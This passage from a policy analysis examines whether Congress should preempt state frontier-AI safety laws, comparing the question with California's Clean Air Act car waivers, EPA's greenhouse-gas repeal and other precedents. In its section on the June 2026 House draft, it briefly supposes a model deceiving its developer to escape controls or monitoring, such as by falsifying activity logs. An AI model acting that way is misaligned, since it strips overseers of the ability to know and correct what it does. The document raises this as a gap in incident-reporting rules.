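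Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit tied to the network. But Anthropic does not allow its donations to the nonprofit to go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

Gage, citing a tracker of federal filings up to November 6, reports that groups that favor safety rules or campaign against the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the Leading the Future side. Stan cites another tracker, which gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. In both counts, people who work in AI paid for a good part of both sides' spending, so the split was not simply between the industry and its critics.

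In the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not send an opponent of safety rules to Congress.

Leading the Future says AI rules should come from Washington, and Bores was running for Congress. The network's spending is therefore easier to explain as a response to the kind of rules he writes than as an objection to state regulation, though it may have feared that he would vote against preemption.

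In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where two of its groups spent $4.8 million. It won mainly in safe seats, and those wins are little evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such wins also inflated the record of the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which reported backing winners in 86 of 93 races but had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

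The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two groups set out to punish candidates friendly to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Most of the 11 were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the broader swing toward Democrats.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Poll respondents can call many things a major factor, and Hashim's reading fits the size of the national swing better. But he expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, which may be the more important effect. Altman had already said in October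 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Carmakers and oil companies, developers and investors

Carmakers had to follow California's car standards but could negotiate a settlement with the state, as five did under the 2019 framework. Fuel producers had nothing to gain from settling and kept suing after the carmakers had stopped.

AI developers and investors only partly match the roles of carmakers and oil companies, respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic can accept state laws that resemble what they already do, while Andreessen Horowitz, with stakes in many young companies, has more reason to worry about future state laws. But OpenAI's president funds the same political network as Andreessen and Horowitz, and Meta and Microsoft backed Cruz's framework even though they develop AI. xAI, also a developer, has gone to court most persistently, suing over AI laws in California, Colorado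 and Minnesota.

Investors also lack the fuel producers' motive, because publishing a safety plan doesn't shrink the market for AI the way an electric car quota shrinks the market for gasoline. An investor would therefore struggle to show a court that SB 53 had harmed it, whereas the Supreme Court accepted in 2025 that fuel producers had standing. Investors would have much more reason to sue over a state law that could delay or block AI releases, because it would directly threaten their returns.

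### One rule or no rule?

A company that sincerely wants one national rule and a company that wants hardly any rules can make the same argument against a state bill. Their positions on federal proposals are a better way to tell them apart.

| Federal proposal | A company that wants one binding national rule | A company that wants few rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption with no federal duties, as in the 2025 moratorium | Has little reason to support it | Supports it |
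| Binding duties that displace state ones, as in the FRONTIER Act when introduced | Supports it | Opposes it, unless it expects something worse |
| Binding duties that states may exceed | Dislikes it | Dislikes it |

The option in the last row has now been proposed. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that turns its preemption clause into a federal floor, Broadband Breakfast reports. The full text is not yet out. Many companies will probably object, but their objections won't be much evidence of their motives, because they would still face different state rules under a floor. Their response to the July version was a better test, and the lack of endorsements from developers counts somewhat against them.

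On this test, Andreessen Horowitz seems closest to wanting few rules on how companies develop models, although it accepts laws against harmful uses of AI. CCIA leans the same way. It welcomed the White House framework of March 2026, although the framework lacked binding safety duties. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because of the risk of fragmentation, but he signed it. There is less evidence on Meta and Microsoft, since being listed as supporters of a framework doesn't show which parts of it they care about. Google's record is too sparse to judge.

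Anthropic says that AI safety is best regulated federally, but it puts strong rules ahead of uniform ones. It has supported state laws in the meantime and would give them up only for stricter federal rules.

OpenAI's sincerity is hard to judge. In 2025 it wanted preemption with no binding federal duties in return, and in 2026 it offered to accept such duties. It may have changed its mind about the risks, as many people did that year. But by June 2026 California and New York had enacted frontier laws and the moratorium had failed, so having no rules was no longer realistic. By then, even a company that had wanted no rules would have asked for a single moderate federal law. The same support in 2024, when OpenAI might have had something to lose by offering it, would have been much better evidence of sincerity. Hashim expects more companies to soften their positions now that Democrats have won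 Congress, and the same doubt will apply to them.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of companies' motives. The carmakers' private letters from the 1960s showed that they were trying to hold off California's exhaust limits. Without such documents, the changes that companies request in a bill are better evidence than their statements about it. A company that only wants uniformity should concentrate on the preemption clause and leave the audits, penalties and whistleblower protections alone. It should also want Congress to give the federal evaluator enough money and staff to do its job.

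AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Developers' responses to this request are another test of whether they want a working national rule. A large developer that does want one gives up little by agreeing, because it already has to comply with the state laws.

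## When states are barred and no federal rule takes their place

A regulatory gap exists when states may not regulate a subject and no binding federal rule covers it. Congress can create one immediately by barring state laws without replacing them, as the 2025 AI moratorium would have done. A gap can also open decades later, if Congress bars state rules because a federal agency already regulates the subject and the agency then repeals its own rule while the bar remains. Something close to this happened to greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2025 and 2026.

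### How the federal limits ended

Two federal programs restrained carbon dioxide from new cars, NHTSA's fuel economy standards and EPA's greenhouse gas standards.

The fuel economy program lost its penalties first. The tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 cut the fine for missing the standards to zero, and NHTSA told carmakers it would not collect fines for models going back to 2022. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid about $190 million for missing the 2019 and 2020 standards. In December 2025, NHTSA proposed lowering the target for 2031 models from 50.4 to about 34.5 miles per gallon.

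EPA's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles rested on its 2009 endangerment finding, a formal judgment that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers public health and welfare. Once EPA makes such a finding, the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards. On February 12, 2026, EPA announced that it was withdrawing the finding. Its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on April 20, also repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines, starting with 2012 models. It left limits on smog-forming pollutants in place.

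EPA gave three main reasons:

1. "Air pollution" in section 202(a) of the act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so the section does not cover climate change.
2. Congress must speak clearly before an agency may decide a question of such economic and political importance, and it had not done so.
3. The standards were futile. EPA estimated that cutting emissions from American vehicles by half, roughly what its 2024 standards required, would reduce warming by 0.019°C by 2100.

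In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) put the savings in vehicle costs at over $1.3 trillion. But it wrote in the rule that it had not relied on its economic analysis for any part of the decision.

Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007. The Court also called American vehicles' contribution to greenhouse gases "meaningful" by any standard. EPA replies that later rulings have narrowed what agencies may do without clear instructions from Congress. That is a serious argument before the current Court, which has limited EPA's power over greenhouse gases from other sources.

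Health and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit on February 18. Massachusetts, California, New York, 19 other states and several large cities followed in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. In May a group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal during the case. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones 2026) reported that the case was still pending on November 19. If it lasts into 2029, a new administration could stop defending the repeal, as earlier administrations abandoned their predecessors' positions on California's waivers.

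Kranz and colleagues found that industry largely did not ask EPA to withdraw the finding, and that many companies and trade groups worried that doing so would invite lawsuits and new state rules. But after the standards were repealed, carmakers opposed reinstating them, telling the D.C. Circuit in June that reinstatement would force them into "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of combustion-engine vehicles (Guillén 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*).

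California and the states that copied its older greenhouse gas limits can still enforce them, but those limits stay at the 2025 level indefinitely. In the other states, which account for about 60 percent of new car registrations, no law backed by a fine now limits carbon dioxide from new cars.

### Does the bar on state standards survive?

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars states from setting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. If EPA has no power to limit a pollutant from cars, that ban may not cover state limits on the same pollutant.

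EPA wrote in its repeal of the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles that the ban on state standards "continues to apply by its own force" whether or not there are federal ones, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*. The wording of section 209(a) supports this, because it covers standards for "emissions" without mentioning air pollution or requiring a federal standard for the same gas. Congress could have written a narrower ban, as it did in section 209(c), on vehicle parts, which applies only when a federal regulation on the part "is in effect".

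The states' best reply is that EPA cannot treat climate change as outside the statutory scheme and still claim that state limits meant to address it are barred. Sections 202(a) and 209(a) belong to the same scheme, in which states gave up their power over new cars and the federal government took it on. A state could also invoke the presumption in favor of state health and safety laws.

The states would make this argument as a fallback. They are asking the D.C. Circuit to restore the endangerment finding, and if they win, EPA will regain authority over greenhouse gases and the question will largely disappear. If they lose, a state could test the argument by adopting a limit without a waiver and waiting to be sued.

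The ban will probably survive, because EPA has the stronger argument on the text and courts now usually give text more weight than what Congress was trying to achieve, where the states' argument is stronger. A new waiver would also be hard to get. California's standards must be consistent with section 202(a) to receive one, and EPA now reads that section as excluding climate change, so it could say that no greenhouse gas standard qualifies.

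Even if the states won on section 209(a), they would still face EPCA, the fuel economy law. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against CARB in March, states that EPCA bars related state rules "when a federal fuel economy standard is in effect". The bar would lift if NHTSA had no standard at all, but even a weak standard with no fine for missing it keeps the states out, provided the courts accept that EPCA covers limits on carbon dioxide.

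A preemption clause for AI could have the same flaw. If it takes effect whenever a federal rule exists, a later administration could remove the rule's requirements while the states remained barred from responding.

### Which AI duties would have lapsed?

Congress considered the moratorium before any of the three state frontier laws existed. The final version of the moratorium applied only to states that accepted federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its laws by turning the money down.

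The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have replaced most of the state duties with federal ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws, and it is the source for what the comparison below says about the draft.

| State duty | Moratorium, where it applied | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|
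| Publish and follow a safety framework | Lapses | A similar federal duty replaces it |
| Publish a report with each new model | Lapses | Replaced, but only for developers with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Report catastrophic risks from internal use | Lapses | A confidential federal reporting channel replaces it |
| Report safety incidents | Lapses | Replaced, with 15 days to report instead of the 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
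| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois) | Lapses | A broader federal review replaces it |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Probably lapses, leaving general employment law | A federal ban on retaliation replaces part of it |
| File ownership and business details with a state agency (New York and Illinois) | Lapses | Lapses without a replacement |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk (California) | Lapses, leaving general consumer law | Probably lapses, leaving general consumer law |

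The moratorium would have left no specific safety duty in force in a state where it applied. The draft would have left smaller gaps, mostly in the details. Unlike California and Illinois law, the draft did not require developers to tell employees about their rights or to give them a way to report problems anonymously inside the company.

The most serious gap concerned deception. Unlike the state laws, the draft's definition of a safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. If a model falsified its activity logs to hide what it had done, the developer would have had to report it only if the episode also fit another category, such as loss of control. The draft's definition was broader than the state laws' in one way, since it did not require anyone to suffer harm.

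The draft also relied on the Commerce Department, which would have licensed the auditors. If a future secretary licensed none, the federal review could not take place, and Illinois could not bring back its own audit until preemption expired after three years. State attorneys general could sue if the Justice Department refused to, the safeguard that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan emphasized, but they could not license an auditor or write rules that the Commerce Department had failed to write.

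Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, proposes that a federal law displace state laws only on the subjects it covers, so a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers would displace only state laws on those subjects. This would prevent most gaps on the day a law passes, but gaps could still open later, because an agency can repeal or neglect a rule after Congress has limited state authority in exchange for it.

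### May Congress bar state laws and put nothing in their place?

In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorizing sports betting but did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey later repealed parts of its ban, and the sports leagues sued, arguing that the repeal amounted to authorizing sports betting.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies, but does not let it order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them from passing laws. Congress could regulate sports betting directly, but if it chose not to, "each State is free to act on its own".

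Alito then had to explain why ordinary preemption is still allowed, since many preemption clauses are also worded as commands to states. He answered that a valid clause must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must be best read as regulating private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them rights.

Opponents of the AI moratorium can argue that it failed this test. It imposed no duties on AI developers and barred states from enforcing certain laws, much as the 1992 law did. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the ruling as requiring Congress to set up a federal scheme that regulates the companies concerned.

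That reading is probably too strict. Alito used the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as an example of valid preemption. The act bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and Congress passed it while removing most federal control over fares. Alito read it as giving airlines a federal right to set their fares free of state rules. Congress could write an AI moratorium that similarly gives developers a right to build models subject only to federal law, even if little such law existed. The challengers would answer that airlines remained under close federal safety regulation. A court might accept that distinction, but *Murphy* does not clearly require it.

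Congress may generally attach conditions to its grants as long as it does not coerce the states, so *Murphy* also gives states little help against a moratorium tied to federal money. The House draft of June 2026 is even less vulnerable to a *Murphy* challenge because it would have regulated developers directly. The ruling gives states an argument against the crudest kind of preemption, but Congress can mostly avoid that argument through careful drafting.

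Congress can also leave a gap deliberately, as it did with airline fares in 1978, when it decided that competition would control them better than any government could. Bullock accepts that such a choice can be wise, but notes that this one covered a narrow subject regulators had understood for decades and left most state aviation laws in place. Neither was true of the moratorium. The case for leaving catastrophic risk to competition is also weaker, because passengers can compare fares, while most of the people an AI-assisted attack might kill are not the developer's customers.

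### Vermont's food labels

Congress can leave a temporary gap even when it promises a federal replacement. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The law took effect on July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a federal law that immediately barred such state labeling requirements and gave the Agriculture Department two years to write a national standard.

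The department published the standard in December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. For more than five years, no American law in force required the labels. The federal rule let companies replace printed words with a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and it carried no fines.

Food manufacturers had worried more about the states that might follow Vermont than about Vermont itself. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough of their neighbors acted, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. The prospect of many state laws put pressure on Congress, as it did with cars in the 1960s and AI in 2026.

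Vermont's law is still a weak example of harm from preemption. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk, so the missing labels probably hurt few people. The law is better evidence of how long a gap preemption can leave, because Congress ended it in a day and took more than five years to put a working rule in its place. A similar delay for frontier AI would span several generations of models. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping state laws in force until companies have to comply with the federal ones.

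### What would still protect the public

Supporters of preemption reply that a bar on AI-specific laws leaves many other laws in place, since both the moratorium and the House draft exempted laws that apply generally. Companies have also made voluntary commitments.

| Protection | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tort law, including product liability | Harm caused by carelessness or a defective product | Injured people, and governments for some harms to the public |
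| Consumer protection law | Deceptive claims and unfair business practices | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in some states, consumers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls at companies that agreed to them | Nobody directly |

Tort law can give a company a strong reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, because damages in many cases have no fixed ceiling, while SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. But a victim normally can't sue until the harm has happened, and then has to prove what caused it and find a defendant who can pay. Even the largest developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of an attack that killed thousands. Tort law also does not require a company to tell anyone about a near miss.

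States also cannot count on tort law to survive a federal withdrawal. Several state and local governments have sued oil companies over damage from climate change, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear one of these cases, brought by communities in Colorado. The oil industry and the federal government argue that federal law bars such suits. The Justice Department has also sued New York and Vermont over laws that would make fossil fuel companies pay toward climate damage. Kranz and colleagues note that the government will have to reconcile these positions with EPA's new, narrow reading of the Clean Air Act. The Court could still decide the Colorado case on procedural grounds.

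Consumer protection law is easier for a state to use because an attorney general does not have to wait for a catastrophe. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on such laws, and neither the moratorium nor the House draft would clearly have stopped it. These laws work best when a company has made a specific public claim that turns out to be false. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish their precautions. Without that duty, a cautious company could publish less, leaving prosecutors less to check.

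Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

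If the companies keep to those dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That is a gain, and it includes xAI, which has fought state AI laws in court. But the government cannot fine a company for abandoning a voluntary commitment, and developers that did not sign have made no such commitment. An attorney general could sue a company that falsely claimed to be honoring the accord, though the company could avoid that by openly withdrawing.

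Soon after Congress cancelled the waivers, four of the truck makers that had signed an agreement with California went to court to get out of it. This shows how much such promises can depend on the law behind them. AI companies have signed their accord while three states have safety laws and Congress is considering more. Their signing now is weak evidence of what they would do if Congress removed the state laws and passed nothing to replace them.

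## Would a waiver system work for frontier AI?

States can fill gaps in a federal law on frontier AI if the law lets them add to it. The Clean Air Act lets states add to federal rules in two different ways. Any state may set stricter rules than the federal government for factories and power plants, but only California may write its own standards for new cars, and it needs EPA's permission. People who recommend the act as a model for AI usually mean the first arrangement.

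### Floors, waivers and model laws

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, calls the act a model because federal standards "establish a baseline" that states may exceed, but only California may set its own stricter standards for new cars.

A federal floor has supporters in both parties in Congress. Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act, outlined in November 2026, as a floor, and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to Jacobs's office. The revised FRONTIER Act would also set a floor. A bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI Activity and the Growing Tension Over State Preemption*. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a conflict, and they might find that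 a strict state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

In *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), Hung, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, proposes combining federal minimum duties with waivers. Congress would set the minimums on subjects such as accountability, and states could add to them. The precedent is section 110 of the Clean Air Act, under which states write their own plans for meeting federal air quality limits.

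Hung models AI waivers on those in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, rather than on California's waivers for car standards. A Medicaid waiver lets a state depart from federal rules provisionally, and officials can review and revise the arrangement. Hung would use AI waivers to test safeguards against employment discrimination and biased predictive policing. These safeguards suit a trial because a state can compare outcomes before and after. A state would learn little from that comparison about a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. If states may already exceed a federal floor, they need a waiver only to do less than the federal rule requires, or something different.

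None of these proposals has an equivalent of section 177, which lets other states adopt California's car standards if they copy them exactly. Hung comes closest by suggesting that federal agencies write benchmarks and reward states for adopting them, for example with grants, but states could change or ignore the benchmarks. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers adapted to two standards but not more, so AI developers might prefer section 177's stricter requirement of exact copying.

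Some critics object to any scheme that lets a large state go further than Congress. Adam Thierer, in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, said that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". A waiver system could prevent that, unlike a federal minimum that states may exceed, if the deciding official were allowed to refuse a rule whose costs fall mainly on other states. Section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act does not let EPA deny a waiver on that ground.

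Bullock objects to settling the division of power in advance, and compares it to furnishing an office building before the blueprints are drawn. A few years after the airplane was invented, nobody could have said who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. The car waiver is a partial counterexample. Congress settled the basic division in 1967, adjusted it in 1977 and 1990, and kept it for more than half a century. But Congress did not foresee limits on carbon dioxide, and the scheme broke down over them.

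### California asks to require audits

Suppose Congress requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. Suppose it also bars states from adding duties to prevent catastrophic risk, but lets California apply for a waiver under the three tests that EPA uses for cars. On February 1, 2027, California asks to require a yearly independent audit starting January 1, 2029. The auditor would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

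California might not be eligible for an AI waiver. In 1967 Congress limited the car exception to states that had regulated exhaust before a certain date. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that, of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires outside audits. If Congress favored the state that acted first on audits, as it did with exhaust, Illinois would get the exception. This section assumes that any state with a frontier law may apply.

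#### Is the state's program at least as protective?

California would make this judgment itself, and the federal agency could reject it only if it were arbitrary and capricious. California's judgment should easily meet that standard, since the state would keep every federal duty and add an audit requirement. Opponents could argue that audits lead companies to promise less, because a modest framework is easier to follow. That is a fair criticism of audits that check only compliance, but California's auditors would also judge the framework itself, which answers most of the objection.

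The test is much harder to apply if California wants to trade one protection for another. Suppose it also offers audited companies 30 days to report an incident instead of 15. Nobody knows how much delay an audit would make up for. When California allowed more carbon monoxide from 1983 cars than the federal government did, in return for less nitrogen oxide, regulators could measure both gases and estimate their effects on the air. The AI trade would probably still pass, but only because the test defers to the state.

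#### Does the state face compelling and extraordinary conditions?

California would probably lose a waiver request for frontier AI because the risks aren't particular to the state. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, people in Ohio are in as much danger as people in Los Angeles. EPA denied California's greenhouse gas waiver in 2008 partly because carbon dioxide spreads evenly around the world, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

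The broader reading of this test let California point to its smog in the car disputes. That reading would help much less with AI, because no local problem like smog justifies the program.

California's best argument is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. A theft of model weights or a loss of control during internal testing could happen there, and many of the employees who might report a danger live there. These facts make California a convenient place to supervise the industry, but they don't show that Californians face an unusual risk. Congress made an exception for California in 1967 because of the state's smog, even though the car factories were in Michigan.

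A better case can be made for letting the industry's home state regulate it, though that case does not fit this test. Massachusetts and New York could adopt strict car standards knowing that much of the cost would fall on companies elsewhere. California would lose jobs and tax revenue if it drove AI developers away, so it has a reason to consider the costs of its rules. But the same incentive could make it too lenient. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a theory that each problem should be handled by the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. No state meets that condition for catastrophic AI risk.

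Congress could replace the requirement for local conditions with a test of whether the federal law leaves a serious danger unaddressed. California could then argue that Congress required companies to publish their precautions but gave nobody the job of checking them. But every other state could make the same argument, so Congress would need another way to limit the number of different rules. It could accept only one state standard on each subject and let other states copy it.

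#### Is the rule feasible in the time allowed?

Companies would have 23 months from the request to the first audits. That should be enough time to check whether a developer does what it promises in its framework. Illinois will require such checks a year earlier, and six large companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

It is harder to say whether auditors could judge the framework itself by 2029. They have no agreed way to measure whether precautions against a catastrophe are adequate, and they would be examining models that nobody had built when California applied. For cars, this test takes its criteria from section 202(a). A federal law that only required disclosure would have no comparable provision, so Congress would have to write one.

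The agency might therefore approve the compliance check and refuse the judgment of adequacy, which would protect the public more. Even the compliance check would pass only if the administrator read the second test generously. Opponents would bear the burden of proof, as they do with car waivers, but they could meet it on the second test just by showing that the danger is the same in every state.

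### How frontier models differ from cars

The car waiver worked for decades partly because of what cars are and who was regulating them.

| What helped the waiver work | New cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable standard | Grams of pollutant per mile in a standard test | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| A product that companies can build in two versions | Carmakers sold separate California versions in 1975 | One model usually serves every state |
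| Long product cycles | Companies design cars years ahead, and limits apply by model year | OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex in six months |
| A state agency with engineers | CARB has well over 1,000 employees and its own test laboratories | California divides the work among its emergency office, technology department and attorney general |
| A large consumer market | California had 11 percent of national new car sales in 2021 | California has a large market and is home to many of the developers |

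The most important difference between cars and AI is how far the effects of a state's mistakes would spread. California's mistakes with cars were costly, but they were mostly confined to California and the states that chose to follow it. An article in Lawfare argues that a state that regulates training risks changing the product for the entire country. A developer could in theory train a separate model for one state, but would have to pay for much of the work twice.

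This objection is much weaker for audits, which don't require a second model. A company could also vary some safeguards by state, such as who may use a model for biology research. Congress could therefore offer waivers for audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection but keep rules on training federal. But states could not then adopt the rules that might do most to make a model safe.

#### Who would do the technical work?

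When Congress created the exception for cars, California already had people who could test companies' claims. CARB's newest laboratory, in Riverside, opened in 2021 and cost about $419 million to build.

SB 53 created nothing comparable. It does not require any of the state offices that administer it to test models. A second Lawfare article, about the vetoed SB 1047, asked whether a state with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales could recruit the experts it would need. It also noted that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence.

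An audit rule would ease the pay problem by moving much of the technical work to private auditors, whom the developers would pay. The state would still need enough experts to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. California could build that staff over several years, as it did for cars, but without a waiver it might hesitate to hire people to enforce a rule it could not adopt.

The federal government would also struggle to judge a waiver request, because its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a small budget. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines, by contrast has thousands of scientists. A small federal office would have to rely heavily on what California and the developers told it.

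#### How long would a decision take?

EPA took three and a half years to grant California's first greenhouse gas waiver. A wait of that length ending in December 2026 would have started in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The waiver for California's second set of rules on diagnostic computers took more than six years.

These were among the slowest cases, and the greenhouse gas delay was largely political. After President Obama took office, EPA needed just over five months to reconsider its denial and grant the waiver. Even five months is a long time for a rule about the risks of a particular model, since the company may have replaced it by then. Delay would matter less for a yearly audit because it applies to the company, whichever model it is selling.

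State AI laws now take effect without any federal decision. A waiver system would help states only if Congress would otherwise impose a ceiling. Compared with current law or a federal floor, it would delay state laws and let a federal official block them.

### Could a better design avoid the problems with car waivers?

Congress could give the agency 180 days to decide and treat silence as approval. California would then have an answer by July 31, 2027, which is 17 months before its first audits. But an understaffed agency might refuse a request because it had not finished studying it, and a hostile one could wait until the last day to refuse. An approval by default would also lack written reasons, making it harder to defend in court. Requiring a written explanation for every refusal would help with the first two problems.

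Limits on withdrawal would address reversals like EPA's in 2019, when it withdrew a waiver mainly because it had changed its reading of the law. Congress could allow withdrawal only if the state broke the waiver's conditions or new evidence showed that the rule was doing serious harm. It could also exempt waivers from the Congressional Review Act, as it has exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

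The objection is that regulators know less about AI than about exhaust, so they are more likely to approve a bad rule and should be free to correct it. That could justify four-year AI waivers that regulators could withdraw early only for a violation or serious harm. This limit would not bind Congress. By April 2025, members had introduced three bills to restrict or end California's power over car standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. One, the Stop CARB Act, would have cancelled every existing waiver.

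Congress could also take the decision away from officials who answer to the president. A commission with members from both parties and staggered terms would be less likely to reverse itself after an election. CAISI is another candidate. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the House draft of June 2026 would have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and put it in charge of the federal audit and transparency rules. But that draft still relied on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss.

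A commission might not stay independent either. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down protections that kept presidents from firing the heads of two federal agencies at will. Voters may also reasonably want an elected president, rather than a commission, to be responsible for waiver decisions that affect national security.

The fourth option is a sunset clause, which ends preemption on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers in return for preempting four kinds of state AI law for three years. In November 2025, when ChatGPT had been public for less than three years, Bullock wrote that even three years may be too long and suggested two.

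A short preemption period makes planning harder for companies, which would have to prepare for state rules that might not return. Congress might also extend preemption without examining how the federal rules had worked.

The effect of an expiry date depends on which provisions it covers. Trahan's office said the June draft would end only preemption after three years. DLA Piper wrote that the draft's transparency and audit sections would also end then. On DLA Piper's reading, the states would have regained their powers on the day the federal duties ended, and any state that had repealed its own law in the meantime would have had nothing in force.

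A sunset clause also makes a waiver less useful. If preemption lasts two years and the agency takes 18 months to decide, a state that wins a waiver gains only six months. Congress would do better to set a short ceiling without waivers, or a long one with waivers and a firm deadline for the agency's decisions. A federal floor would need neither waivers nor a deadline, because states could exceed it without permission.
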